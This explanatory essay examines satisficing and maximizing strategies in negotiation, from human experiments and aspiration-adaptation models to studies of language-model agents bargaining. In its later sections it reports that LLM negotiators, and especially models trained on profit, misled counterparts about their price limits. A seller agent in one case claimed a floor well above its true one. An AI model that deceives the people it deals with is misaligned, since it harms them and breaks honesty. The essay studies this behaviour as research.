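Modest aspirations could help most with unwanted impasses, though misjudged limits are only one cause of these. Forced impasses are harder to interpret. One side may have had a better alternative, wanted a reputation for toughness, or been punishing the other for an insulting offer. Rigid satisficers that hold out for their full aspiration can also force an impasse.

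Impasses are much rarer in the laboratory, where the instructions often push people to agree. Schweinsberg and colleagues searched more than 175 negotiation exercises and found 3,055 words indicating agreement but 232 indicating impasse. In one comparison of American and Taiwanese negotiators, 29% of the pairs failed to agree. The researchers then added a sentence to the instructions that gave people the goal of reaching an agreement worth as many points as possible, along with a minimum score for a deal, and in the next study only one of 87 pairs failed. A similar sentence in an artificial agent's instructions might change its agreement rate just as much without making it better at finding worthwhile deals.

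Some people will even accept a worse outcome to avoid an impasse. In *Agreement Attraction and Impasse Aversion* (2016), Tuncel, Mislin and colleagues asked people to choose between two outcomes. People chose the outcome that was worse for them significantly more often when it was labelled "Agreement" than when it was labelled "Option A", and they avoided the better outcome significantly more often when it was labelled "Impasse" than when it was labelled "Option B". In a face-to-face negotiation, a substantial proportion accepted a deal worse than their best alternative. Both the appeal of agreement and the dislike of impasse played a part, but the second was the stronger motive.

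Negotiators who want to avoid an impasse may accept deals that are worse for them than not trading, which a satisficer with an aspiration above its reservation value never does. Suppose the bicycle seller has an offer of 50 from the dealer, the buyer can get an equally good bicycle elsewhere for 46, and each would give up 3 to avoid an impasse. They might then agree on 48, which leaves each of them 2 worse off than if they had not traded. An agent trained mainly to reach agreements could make the same mistake. It would reach agreement more often than a sensible satisficer, but the extra deals would leave the two sides worse off in total.

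Accepting too little can also mislead the other side. When the seller accepts 48 despite a limit of 50, the buyer will naturally think that the limit is 48 or lower. If the buyer then expects to pay 48 for the next bicycle, the seller has to accept another loss or cause the impasse that it was trying to avoid.

### Do satisficers miss trades across several issues?

When a negotiation covers only a price, stopping early changes who gets the surplus but doesn't reduce it. With several issues, the first acceptable deal may leave both sides worse off than another deal would. Suppose two business partners are splitting up and have to divide their tools and clients. The first partner values the tools at 70 and the clients at 30, and the second values them the other way around. Splitting both in half gives each partner 50, but each would get 70 if the first took all the tools and the second took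 all the clients.

Two satisficers with aspirations of 50 would accept the even split and stop, missing out on another 40 between them. If their aspirations were 60, they would have to reject the even split and look for something better, and they might find the right trade. That trade is worth 140 in total, so, unlike in the demand game, both can have their 60, with 20 left over.

High aspirations help only if the partners realize that such a trade could exist. *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* reports strong evidence that people begin by assuming the total is fixed, so that one side's gain must be the other's loss. Two partners who believed this would think that demands of 60 and 60 could not both be met, and might give up. Many negotiators become less biased as they talk and discover joint gains, but those who keep underestimating the potential for such gains do less well. A satisficer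 that accepts the first adequate offer ends the negotiation with less chance to learn this.

The assumption of a fixed total may be less common than this suggests. In another pair of studies, only a minority of people showed it when they estimated the other side's payoff after a negotiation. Most estimates fitted the simpler assumption that the other side had done as well as they had, even when one side's gain really was the other's loss. This result is hard to reconcile with Larrick and Wu's finding that people think they have won most of the surplus.

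In several experiments by Neale and co-authors, which Thompson summarizes, negotiators with clear and challenging goals earned more, both individually and jointly, than those with vaguer or lower ones. But pressing hard can hide a useful trade. *To Match or Not to Match?* notes that after competitive bargaining, one side may not notice when the other proposes a trade-off that benefits both. If one partner has spent an hour demanding more of everything, the other may see an offer to give up the client list as just another tactic.

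People don't always need to know each other's priorities to find good trades. In experiments where bargainers negotiated both a price and which issues to include, they often settled on the efficient set of issues without information about the individual issues. Beneficial deals depended heavily on being able to negotiate over bundles of issues. More information led to more agreements when the surplus was small, but could lead to fewer when it was large, because people took more risks and disagreed about what was fair. Successful bargainers tended to meet the other side's latest demand halfway.

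Program on Negotiation's *A Worse Deal than You Think?* adds that Larrick and Wu suspect people also overestimate how much of the available joint gains they have found. If so, a negotiator who sees nothing left to improve may be wrong even after a long search. The two partners could protect themselves by signing the even split first and agreeing to replace it only with a deal both prefer. They could then look for the better trade without risking an impasse, but a partner who is satisfied with 50 would have no reason to start looking.

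## Can a maximizer exploit a satisficer?

Suppose the partner who prefers the tools is content with 50, and the partner who prefers the clients is a maximizer who knows this. The maximizer can offer five-sevenths of the tools, which are worth exactly 50 to the satisficer, and keep everything else, which is worth about 79 to the maximizer. The satisficer gets the same value as under the even split, so the maximizer takes all the gain from the trade. That gain is smaller than it could be, because two-sevenths of the tools go to the partner who values them less.

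### Finding the threshold

A maximizer that doesn't know the other side's aspiration can find it by experiment if the two deal repeatedly. It lowers its offer until the other side refuses, returns to the last offer that worked, and keeps the rest of the surplus from then on.

Suppose the bicycle seller, who has an outside option of 40 and is content with 46, sells one bicycle a week to the same buyer, who would pay up to 60. The buyer pays 50 in the first week and then offers 1 less each week. The seller accepts 49, 48, 47 and 46, but refuses 45. The refusal costs the buyer the 10 he would have gained by paying 50 again, but the four cheaper bicycles have already saved him 10. From the seventh week he pays 46, which saves him 4 a week compared with 50, as long as the seller's aspiration stays the same.

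*How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) formalizes the last step. A proposer decides how far to push a measure that each responder can veto, and every responder has a known, fixed limit on what it will tolerate. The proposer does best by going exactly to the limit of the least tolerant responder. A demanding party can therefore protect modest ones if the proposer must offer everyone the same terms. The developer who bought ten plots could pay each owner a different price, so the modest owners got no protection.

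A fixed threshold is unusually easy to exploit because it is a single number. Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020), in *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games*, studied opponents who choose at random but favour better actions. They proved that finding the best strategy against such an opponent is NP-hard in games with several moves and hidden information, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But randomness protects only partially, since they also found an approximate method that exploited these opponents better than earlier methods did.

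### Has a satisfied agent lost anything?

By its own standard, the seller does as well at 46 as at 60, so the buyer's experiment has not harmed it. The aspiration even acts as a commitment that protects the seller from a final offer of 41, which a maximizer would accept.

The bicycles' owner may see it differently. If the seller is an agent acting for an owner who wants as much money as possible, the owner gets 6 of the surplus of 20 each week and the buyer gets 14. The owner does better than with the dealer's offer, but could have got more with a tougher agent and so has a reason to switch to one. Whether this counts as harm depends on who set the aspiration of 46. An owner who said that 46 was enough has nothing to object to, but if a designer chose it to make the agent easy to deal with, the owner gets less money for the sake of other people's convenience.

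An agent can also accept less than its owner would get with no deal. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) presented twelve language models with a fixed schedule of offers to accept or refuse. Three models had no refusal threshold. In all 540 games, one of these accepted 10 points when refusing would have guaranteed it 40, which would have lost an owner 16,200 points. The loss came from having no aspiration level rather than a modest one. Only one of the twelve models set its threshold at the value of the outside option.

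### Aspirations that adapt

A seller with a fixed aspiration of 46 never learns that buyers would pay more. Simon's sellers do learn, since their aspirations move with experience. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, turned this idea into a precise rule for two players who meet again and again. A player repeats its last action if the payoff met its aspiration. If the payoff fell short, the player sometimes switches, and a larger shortfall makes switching more likely. After each round, the aspiration moves part of the way towards the latest payoff:

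new aspiration = λ × old aspiration + (1 − λ) × latest payoff

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the aspiration moves. The aspiration also occasionally jumps at random. Karandikar and colleagues showed that two such players cooperate most of the time in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if aspirations move slowly enough and the jumps are rare.

In *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame*, Napel (2002) applied the rule to a small bargaining game. The proposer can offer to split 4 evenly, which the responder always accepts, or make a low offer, keeping 3 and leaving 1. If the responder refuses the low offer, both get nothing. In Napel's main simulation, λ is 0.8, and a dissatisfied player switches with a probability equal to its shortfall, up to 30%.

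The following rounds show one way the game can go if the proposer starts with an aspiration of 2.6 and the responder with 1.6.

| Round | Proposer's aspiration | Responder's aspiration | Offer | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 1.60 | Low, refused | 0 and 0 |
| 2 | 2.08 | 1.28 | Low, refused | 0 and 0 |
| 3 | 1.66 | 1.02 | Even | 2 and 2 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 1.22 | Even | 2 and 2 |
| 5 | 1.78 | 1.38 | Even | 2 and 2 |

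After both of the first two rounds, each player has a 30% chance of switching. In this example, neither switches after round 1, and only the proposer switches after round 2. Both are then satisfied, and they keep dividing the money evenly until a random jump disrupts this. If the responder had switched after round 2 instead, it would have accepted 1 in the third round and probably gone on accepting low offers, because 1 is only 0.02 below its aspiration. Whichever player switches first therefore gets a worse deal than if the other had switched first.

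In Napel's main simulation, the players divided the money evenly about 62% of the time, agreed on a low offer 37% of the time, and failed to agree in only 1.5% of rounds. Players got more on average if they were slower to switch or to adjust their aspirations, but they disagreed more often if both were slow to switch. Frequent random jumps in a player's aspiration also helped that player. An upward jump can start a fight for the better deal, while a downward jump usually does no harm because the other satisficer doesn't notice it, though a maximizer looking for the threshold might.

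People seem to bargain in a similar way. Rosenfeld and Kraus, in *Modeling Agents Based on Aspiration Adaptation Theory*, studied over 100 negotiations between people and two automated agents that negotiated with people. The great majority of the people and agents set targets and lowered them when they couldn't reach them. *Satisficing and fairness in ultimatum bargaining game experiments* (2002) found that a model of adapting aspirations was consistent with 78% to 97% of the behaviour it examined. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model doesn't specify what determines people's initial aspirations and so can fit many patterns.

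### Many satisficers and a shared goal

Stimpson and Goodrich (2003), in *Learning to Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, tried the rule with more players and more actions. Each of N agents has M units of a resource and decides how many to give to a shared goal, keeping the rest for its own goal. Its reward is

(average contribution − k × own contribution) / (M × (1 − k))

where k is between 1/N and 1. If everyone gives everything, each agent gets 1, and if nobody gives anything, each gets 0. But an agent always does better by giving less. With two agents, M = 10 and k = 0.6, an agent that gives nothing to a partner who gives everything gets 1.25, and the partner gets −0.25.

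In their version, a dissatisfied agent picks its next contribution at random from all possible contributions. The agents begin with aspirations that nobody can reach, so at first they all choose at random while their aspirations fall. In the two-agent example, once both aspirations are between 0.9 and 1, the only contributions that satisfy both agents are 10 and 10, and the agents stay at this combination if they reach it. Cooperation is therefore likely if aspirations start high and at similar levels, and fall slowly, which gives the agents time to find the combination by chance.

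In simulations of 500 games, two satisficing agents got average rewards close to 1, and the average fell only gradually as M rose to 20. Larger groups did worse, and with ten agents and a moderate M, the average fell towards 0.5, the reward agents would get by contributing at random. When two agents with two actions each choose at random, they fully cooperate in one round out of four on average, but ten such agents do so in only one out of 1,024.

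Agents that tried to do the best they could against the others usually did worse. Stimpson and Goodrich tested Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent learns from experience how valuable each action is and favours the best. These agents mostly learned to give nothing, but occasionally cooperated. In another method, agents formed beliefs about each other and gave varying weight to expected reward when choosing actions. With five agents, the average reward was 0.5 if they ignored expected reward, 0.36 if they gave it some weight and 0.012 if they followed it closely.

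Stimpson and Goodrich proved that a satisficer whose partner never contributes will probably learn to give nothing too, if its aspiration falls slowly enough. In the two-agent example, the satisficer loses 0.025 for each unit it gives to such a partner. When its aspiration first drops below 0, only giving nothing satisfies it. If it doesn't try this before its aspiration drops below −0.025, it may settle on giving 1 unit every round. By their formula, the chance of learning to give nothing is nearly 60% or more if λ is 0.99, and above 99.9% if λ is 0.999, though the slower agent takes about ten times as long to settle.

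These results depend on agents measuring their payoffs exactly. A cooperating agent's aspiration climbs towards its payoff of 1, so a reading of 0.98 could eventually fall below that aspiration and make the agent abandon a good arrangement for a random action. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) says that earlier research on aspiration-based learning had almost entirely ignored such noise. Stimpson and Goodrich also accept that a coalition of clever agents could manipulate a satisficer.

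### An opponent that never yields

In the social dilemma, a satisficer can protect itself by learning to give nothing, because a selfish partner then gains nothing from it. But in a bargain, a satisficer that adapts to a stubborn partner ends up accepting what the partner offers.

Suppose a maximizer and a satisficer divide 100 in each of a long series of deals. The satisficer starts with an aspiration of 50, refuses anything below its current aspiration, and gets nothing when it refuses. The maximizer could offer 50 every time, or offer 20 and wait for the aspiration to fall. How much the maximizer loses by waiting depends on λ.

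| λ | Refusals before the satisficer accepts 20 | Deal at which the maximizer comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 14th |
| 0.9 | 9 | 25th |
| 0.99 | 92 | 246th |

A satisficer that adapts slowly is therefore worth exploiting only in a long relationship. But the maximizer can go below 20 by waiting again for the satisficer to accept 15, then 10. The satisficer's aspiration can't fall below zero, because it never gets less than that by refusing. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games*, proved a general version of this limit, in which aspiration learners can settle only on individually rational outcomes. The limit is weak, since a division of 99 and 1 meets it.

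The same thing can happen within a single negotiation. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a rule-based negotiator that starts near its target, accepts less as its turns run out, and on its last turn takes anything above its floor. An opponent who knows this can wait for the last turn and offer just over the floor. The agent in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) accepts as little as 10% of the pot when two or fewer rounds remain. When negotiating a price, it also accepts a profitable offer if the other side's price has barely changed over three offers. These rules prevent impasses near a deadline, but they reward an opponent for refusing to concede.

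### Why maximizers can earn less

A maximizer has to tolerate some refusals to exploit a satisficer, and one that considers only the current deal may not find them worthwhile. In *Rationality in context*, Klein, Marx and Scheller (2020) simulated a society of 100 agents in which such maximizers did worse than some other types.

The agents met in random pairs for 10 to 20 rounds and bargained over a surplus of 4 per round. Each could demand 3 or 1. If both demanded 3, they got nothing that round and tried again. When one gave in, it received 1 in each remaining round and the other received 3. If both gave in at the same time, each received 2. An agent's strategy was how many rounds it would hold out.

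There were 20 agents of each of five types. Maximizers held out for as long as seemed worthwhile, given their beliefs about other agents. Experimenters did the same in 90% of pairings and never gave in during the other 10%. Of the other three types, one always gave in immediately, one never gave in, and the third held out one round longer after winning and one round less after losing.

Experimenters earned more than maximizers in every setting Klein and colleagues tested. Agents that never gave in also did better than maximizers in the main simulation, though this depended on the mix of agents. Agents that always gave in earned by far the least.

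The maximizers' problem was poor information. An agent learns exactly when its opponent gives in only by outlasting it. Suppose an agent in a ten-round pairing gives in after two rounds, and its opponent would have given in after three. The agent earns 8 and learns that its opponent would have held out longer, but never finds out that it could have earned 21 by waiting a little longer. Because they gave in early, the maximizers kept underestimating how much they could gain by holding out.

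Klein and colleagues checked this explanation by adding agents that held out like experimenters but ignored what they learned by doing so. These agents earned significantly less than real experimenters, so the information itself was valuable. This is a reason not to maximize one deal at a time, but it doesn't show that satisficing is better, because a maximizer that planned ahead would also experiment, and the agents content with 1 did worst.

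In a second simulation, agents had to pay living costs each round and dropped out if their money ran out. Those modest agents, which always gave in, survived best when costs were between about 0.3 and 1.1 per round, because they never went without income. Above about 1.2, their income was too small and their numbers collapsed. In a third simulation, some agents started with 50 more than the rest. They could afford long standoffs, and by the end the gap between rich and poor had grown to 85. A poor maximizer may therefore lack the money to keep refusing offers, which it must do to exploit a satisficer.

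### Defences and what they cost

A satisficer can refuse to lower its aspiration. Research on the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how this can work against extortion, in which one player adjusts its cooperation so that it gains several times as much as the other. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) identifies "unbending" strategies that make extortion backfire. According to *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024), an extortioner facing a fixed unbending player does best by offering a fair split, and loses more the greedier it is. But this works only if the extortioner is willing to learn, since two players who each rigidly demand 60 out of 100 never make a deal.

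A satisficer can also hide its aspiration. Suppose that in the earlier example of a single offer out of 100, the hidden number between 0 and 80 is the responder's aspiration instead of its outside option. The proposer again offers 50, and 37.5% of responders refuse. A responder content with 30 now gets 50, but one that wants 60 gets nothing, although the proposer would have offered 60 if it had known. Compared with the case where all aspirations are public, the responders' average falls from 40 to 31 and the proposer's from 60 to 31. Secrecy therefore helps modest satisficers and hurts demanding ones. If the two sides deal repeatedly, the proposer can still find the threshold by trying different offers.

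A third defence is to refuse unfair offers just often enough that they don't pay. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, suggests this for agents that can predict each other's decisions. Suppose a proposer divides $10 and the responder thinks $5 is fair. The responder accepts any offer of $5 or more, and accepts a lower offer of q dollars with probability

(5 / (10 − q))^1.01

If the exponent were 1, the proposer would get $5 on average whatever it offered. Because the exponent is slightly higher, the proposer loses a little by offering less. The table compares this rule with how often people refused such offers in one set of results that Yudkowsky cites.

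| Offer | Refusals under the rule | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Refusals by people | Proposer's average against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0% | $5.00 | $5.00 | 4% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 17% | $4.99 | $3.33 | 21% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 29% | $4.98 | $2.14 | 55% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 38% | $4.98 | $1.24 | 73% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 45% | $4.97 | $0.55 | 80% | $1.80 |

A maximizing proposer that knows the rule offers $5, so no deals fail. A commenter on the blog post *Probabilistic Negotiation* pointed out that a rigid threshold of $5 would work just as well against this proposer. The two policies differ when the sides honestly disagree about what is fair. If the proposer thinks $4.90 is fair and offers that, a rigid responder always refuses, while one following the rule refuses only 2% of the time. But if the proposer thinks $3 is fair, 29% of deals fail under the rule, even though neither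 side is trying to exploit the other.

People disagree about fairness. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes experiments with two groups, one of them Kenyan farmers. Almost half of the farmers refused an offer of 30%, and the results suggested that the two groups had different attitudes to fairness.

The rule also assumes that the proposer takes it into account. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* objects that other agents may deliberately ignore everyone else's policy when making demands, expecting others to give way. Suppose a proposer has already committed to offering $2. Following the rule then reduces the responder's average payoff from $2 to $1.24 without changing the offer. The responder could make an exception for such proposers, but that would reward them for committing first.

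Yudkowsky has also proposed replacing refusals with compromises that involve a small loss for both sides. Each side starts with the deal it considers fair, then lists alternatives that are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other. The two should meet at a deal that is wasteful but better than no deal, and neither gains by exaggerating what it considers fair. The objection is that an agent that expects its opponent to back down, and doesn't mind conflict much, may refuse to take part. If it joined, the opponent would have less to fear from a disagreement and might demand more.

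*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how its author used random refusal at work. Before a performance review, he told his boss that he would stay in his job with a probability of 100% if he got the top rating, 90% for an average one, 70% for a below-average one and 50% if he was put on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. He ran a risk analysis team at a financial company, and a commenter warned that the same tactic could permanently damage trust in other workplaces.

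Modest satisficers can make this defence more expensive for everyone else. Suppose some responders accept $3 out of $10 with a probability of 90%, and the proposer can't tell who they are. If nobody is this lenient, responders need to refuse offers of $3 about 29% of the time to make them unprofitable. If half are lenient, the others must refuse 47% of the time. Once about four-fifths are lenient, offering $3 is profitable even if everyone else always refuses.

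## How do today's AI agents bargain?

In the simulations described so far, programmers gave each agent an explicit rule for what to demand and what to accept. A language model instead receives a role, a price limit and a goal in ordinary words, and writes its own messages and offers. It can stop bargaining early without having an aspiration, so researchers have to work out from its behaviour why it stops where it does.

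### Taking the first proposal

When language models can choose among several sellers, they tend to buy from whoever answers first. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which some models shopped for customers and others represented businesses. A customer might want a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched a list of restaurants, messaged some of them and received proposals, which it could accept by paying. An order that missed any requirement was worth nothing to the customer but still cost money.

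The agents accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time. GPT-4.1, the least biased, still chose the first contractor to reply 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. Bansal and colleagues report that replying first typically gives a 10- to 30-fold advantage, which they describe as an advantage of speed over quality. But this ratio compares how often agents chose early and late proposals, so it doesn't show how much quality an agent would give up for a quick reply.

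Bansal and colleagues suggest that the agents were "satisficing with the first acceptable offer", although the agents had been instructed to find the lowest price that met every requirement. Other results from the same market also point to poor search. When the agents received 100 search results instead of three, the customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to do little reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

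A fall of 65% probably means that agents bought meals that missed a requirement, or bought nothing. Higher prices alone would hardly explain losses that large, because the simulation valued a successful order at twice the average price of the items. If the items cost 20 on average, a customer gains 22 by paying 18 and still gains 18 by paying 22. A satisficer whose aspiration was to meet every requirement would have refused the meals that missed one.

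Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they were shown. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that extra conversations give an agent more text to keep track of and make a poor proposal more likely to arrive first. Accepting an early proposal does little harm if every candidate is suitable, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the search tool returned only the three best matches.

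An agent's decision to stop searching can also have little to do with what it has found. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) compared how agents rated the evidence they had gathered with when they stopped searching. Agents with permission to stop did so indiscriminately, and agents with a stated budget tended to stop at the deadline. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, answered early however they had rated the evidence. A similar test for shopping agents would check whether they wait for a good second proposal when the first is clearly inadequate, as a satisficer would.

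### Many deals and much bluffing

Agents that bargain with a single partner usually haggle for several rounds. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B) bargain over groceries with copies of themselves. The models played the sealed-bid game described earlier, but with up to six rounds and a message alongside each price. The Claude and GPT models took about four or five rounds on average, and Qwen took two or three.

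All five models closed between 97.5% and 100% of the deals, whereas maximizers in the one-round version lost 44% of the worthwhile ones. But this game was easier, because the agents had several rounds and a deal was always possible. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's minimum was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's maximum was between $2.10 and $3.00, so every pair could have agreed on $2.10.

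The agents often misled each other about their limits. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate honesty from 0, for an outright lie, to 4, for helping the other side at one's own expense. An agent that kept quiet about its limit without misleading anyone would score 2. Agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when they knew both limits and the other side knew only its own. In another condition, where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller could have accepted as little as $1.32 for a loaf of bread but told the buyer it couldn't go below $2.30. The buyer, whose limit was $2.64, paid $2.30.

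Knowing more than the other side did not help. When only one side knew both limits, it got just 28% to 42% of the surplus on average, although theory predicts that it would get most of it. When both sides knew both limits, they split the surplus almost evenly. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that the informed side conceded towards the other side's opening offer.

Suppose a rice seller would accept as little as $1.40 and knows that the buyer would pay up to $2.80. The seller therefore considers the midpoint, $2.10, fair and opens only a little higher, at $2.40. The buyer knows only that the seller's limit could be as low as $1.20, so it opens near that price, at $1.30. If they meet halfway, the price is $1.85 and the seller gets 32% of the surplus.

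Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found a similar problem in bargains over several issues. Agents given information about the other side's preferences understood it early and accurately, but did not reliably get better deals. They often offered what the other side valued without asking for what they valued most. In the earlier example of two partners splitting up a business, such an agent would see that its partner wants the clients and offer some of them, but might not ask for the tools in return. The opening offers largely determined the final agreement. Requiring agents to say what they wanted in exchange for each concession made individual turns look more strategic, but did not make the agreements more efficient.

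### Training on profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to bargain for profit. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a higher reward. The reward was the model's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. They tried two algorithms, GRPO and CISPO, which limit each update to the model in different ways.

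The table shows how a trained agent that knew both limits changed when it faced an untrained opponent that knew only its own limit. Prices and gains are fractions of the surplus.

| Trained agent | Change in price | Change in own average gain | Change in honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | −0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | −0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | +0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 |
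| Seller, CISPO | +0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 |

The CISPO seller raised prices more than the GRPO seller but gained less, mainly because it lost more deals. Its deal rate fell by 28 percentage points, compared with 13 for the GRPO seller. The CISPO seller's average price was also slightly above the buyer's limit, so buyers who made a deal lost money on average.

The training may have encouraged this by rewarding each attempt according to its rank among the model's 16 attempts at the same bargain, which hides how much is lost when a deal fails. But the ranking was not the whole cause. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained buyers on the actual shares instead, prices still moved by 0.37 to 0.40 in the buyers' favour, and the buyers still became less honest.

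In another experiment, one model learned both roles by bargaining with itself, but the two sides did not split the surplus evenly. With CISPO, when only the buyer knew both limits, the seller's average gain rose by 15% of the surplus and the buyer's fell by 22% of it. Their total gain dropped from 90% of the surplus to 83% because they closed fewer deals. Across the conditions where one side knew more, training one model in both roles cut the total gain by up to 14% of the surplus.

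The change was hardly visible in the messages. In one bargain over salt, the buyer's limit was $6.17 and the seller's was $4.52. Before training, the two sides exchanged pleasantries about a fair price and settled at $5.84. After training, the pleasantries were much the same, but the seller opened at $7.00 and the buyer paid $6.50. The seller had learned to press harder, but the buyer had not learned to walk away from a price above its limit. This evidence comes from one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and a stronger buyer might have refused.

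### Firm openings

Hard bargaining does not always reduce the number of deals. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations over consumer goods among o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The seller posted a price, then the two sides took turns for up to ten rounds, and either could leave. The table covers only the two-thirds of items for which a bargaining zone existed, and its shares are averages over completed deals.

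| Model | Share as buyer | Deals closed as buyer | Share as seller | Deals closed as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

As both seller and buyer, o3 won the largest share and closed the most deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up 55% of its remaining margin per round, more than any other seller. If its limit were $100, it would open at about $304 and drop to about $192 in the next round, just below the other models' opening prices. As a buyer, it conceded more slowly than any other model.

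Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer. It conceded 67% of its remaining margin per round and got the smallest share, yet it also closed the fewest deals. Bergemann and colleagues associate this low deal rate with walking away more often, and Flash ended its negotiations soonest, after 5.7 rounds on average. A satisficer with a modest aspiration would have had no reason to leave while the seller's price was still falling towards that aspiration. As a seller, Flash closed 95% of its deals, so being accommodating did not hurt its deal rate in that role.

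Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to lose some deals by holding firm. It conceded slowly as a seller and won a large share, but it had the lowest deal rate of the five sellers. The comparison can't show that Flash would do better if it opened like o3, because the models differ in many other ways. All of them were also instructed to make aggressive opening offers, so the results don't show how any of them would bargain without that advice.

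### Two stages of training

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two versions of Qwen3, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models first learned to imitate negotiations that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had conducted with itself, which made them hold out for better terms. They then bargained with GPT-4.1 and learned from rewards, which made them close deals.

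The larger model closed 97% of its deals as a seller against GPT-4.1 before training, 49% after imitation and 99% after reinforcement learning. Imitation roughly doubled the models' shares of the surplus in most cases, and reinforcement learning brought them back down. The larger model's share as a seller was 39% before training and 40% after reinforcement learning.

Bergemann and colleagues trace this to the reward, which was zero for walking away but positive for any profitable deal. The larger model's sellers did gain from closing more deals. After imitation, they closed about half of their bargains and won at most 68% of the surplus in those, which averages to no more than 34% across all bargains. After reinforcement learning, they closed nearly all of their bargains and won 40% of the surplus in those.

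But the explanation doesn't fit the smaller model's buyers. The second stage left their deal rate at 70% but cut their share from 41% to 20%. Profit made up only 1 of the 2.5 reward points available. The rest were for correctly formatted actions and consistent offers, which may have steered training away from profit.

The reward also treated a loss-making deal the same as walking away. Before training, the smaller model's sellers agreed to a deal 4% of the time against o3-mini when no profitable deal was possible. Imitation cut this to 0.25%, but reinforcement learning raised it to 6.5%.

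Reinforcement learning therefore made agents softer here and tougher in the grocery experiment, although both experiments rewarded a larger share and gave nothing for failing to agree. The training opponents may explain much of the difference. An untrained Qwen3-8B would sometimes pay more than its limit, which rewarded a seller for pressing for a higher price, while GPT-4.1 bargained better. The models also started out differently, since one group had just learned to hold out. A maximizer's best demand depends on whom it faces, so a designer who trains an agent for profit can't know how hard it will press without considering its training partners.

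### A better agent or a tougher one?

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents trade their belongings. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend and negotiated in the company's chat system without consulting its owner. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees exchanged goods based on only one run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

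Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers for the same item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic cautions that Opus may have been better at finding promising deals, so the price figures could overstate its skill at haggling.

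People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice the disadvantage. Participants rated the results after seeing all four runs, without knowing which model had represented them in each. They rated the fairness of Opus and Haiku deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was even-handed. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An owner may therefore be content with a deal without knowing that a better agent would have got more.

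Telling an agent to be tough made no clear difference. One participant wanted his agent to be nice to his co-workers, while another told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who told their agents to be aggressive got about $6 more for the items they sold, but almost all of this was because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. Buyers who did the same did not pay less. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between models, because participants chose their own instructions, while Anthropic assigned the models at random.

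A different kind of instruction did matter in a study of supply contracts. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models. Listed from weakest to strongest within each company, these were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI; Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro from Google; and Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-Max from Alibaba.

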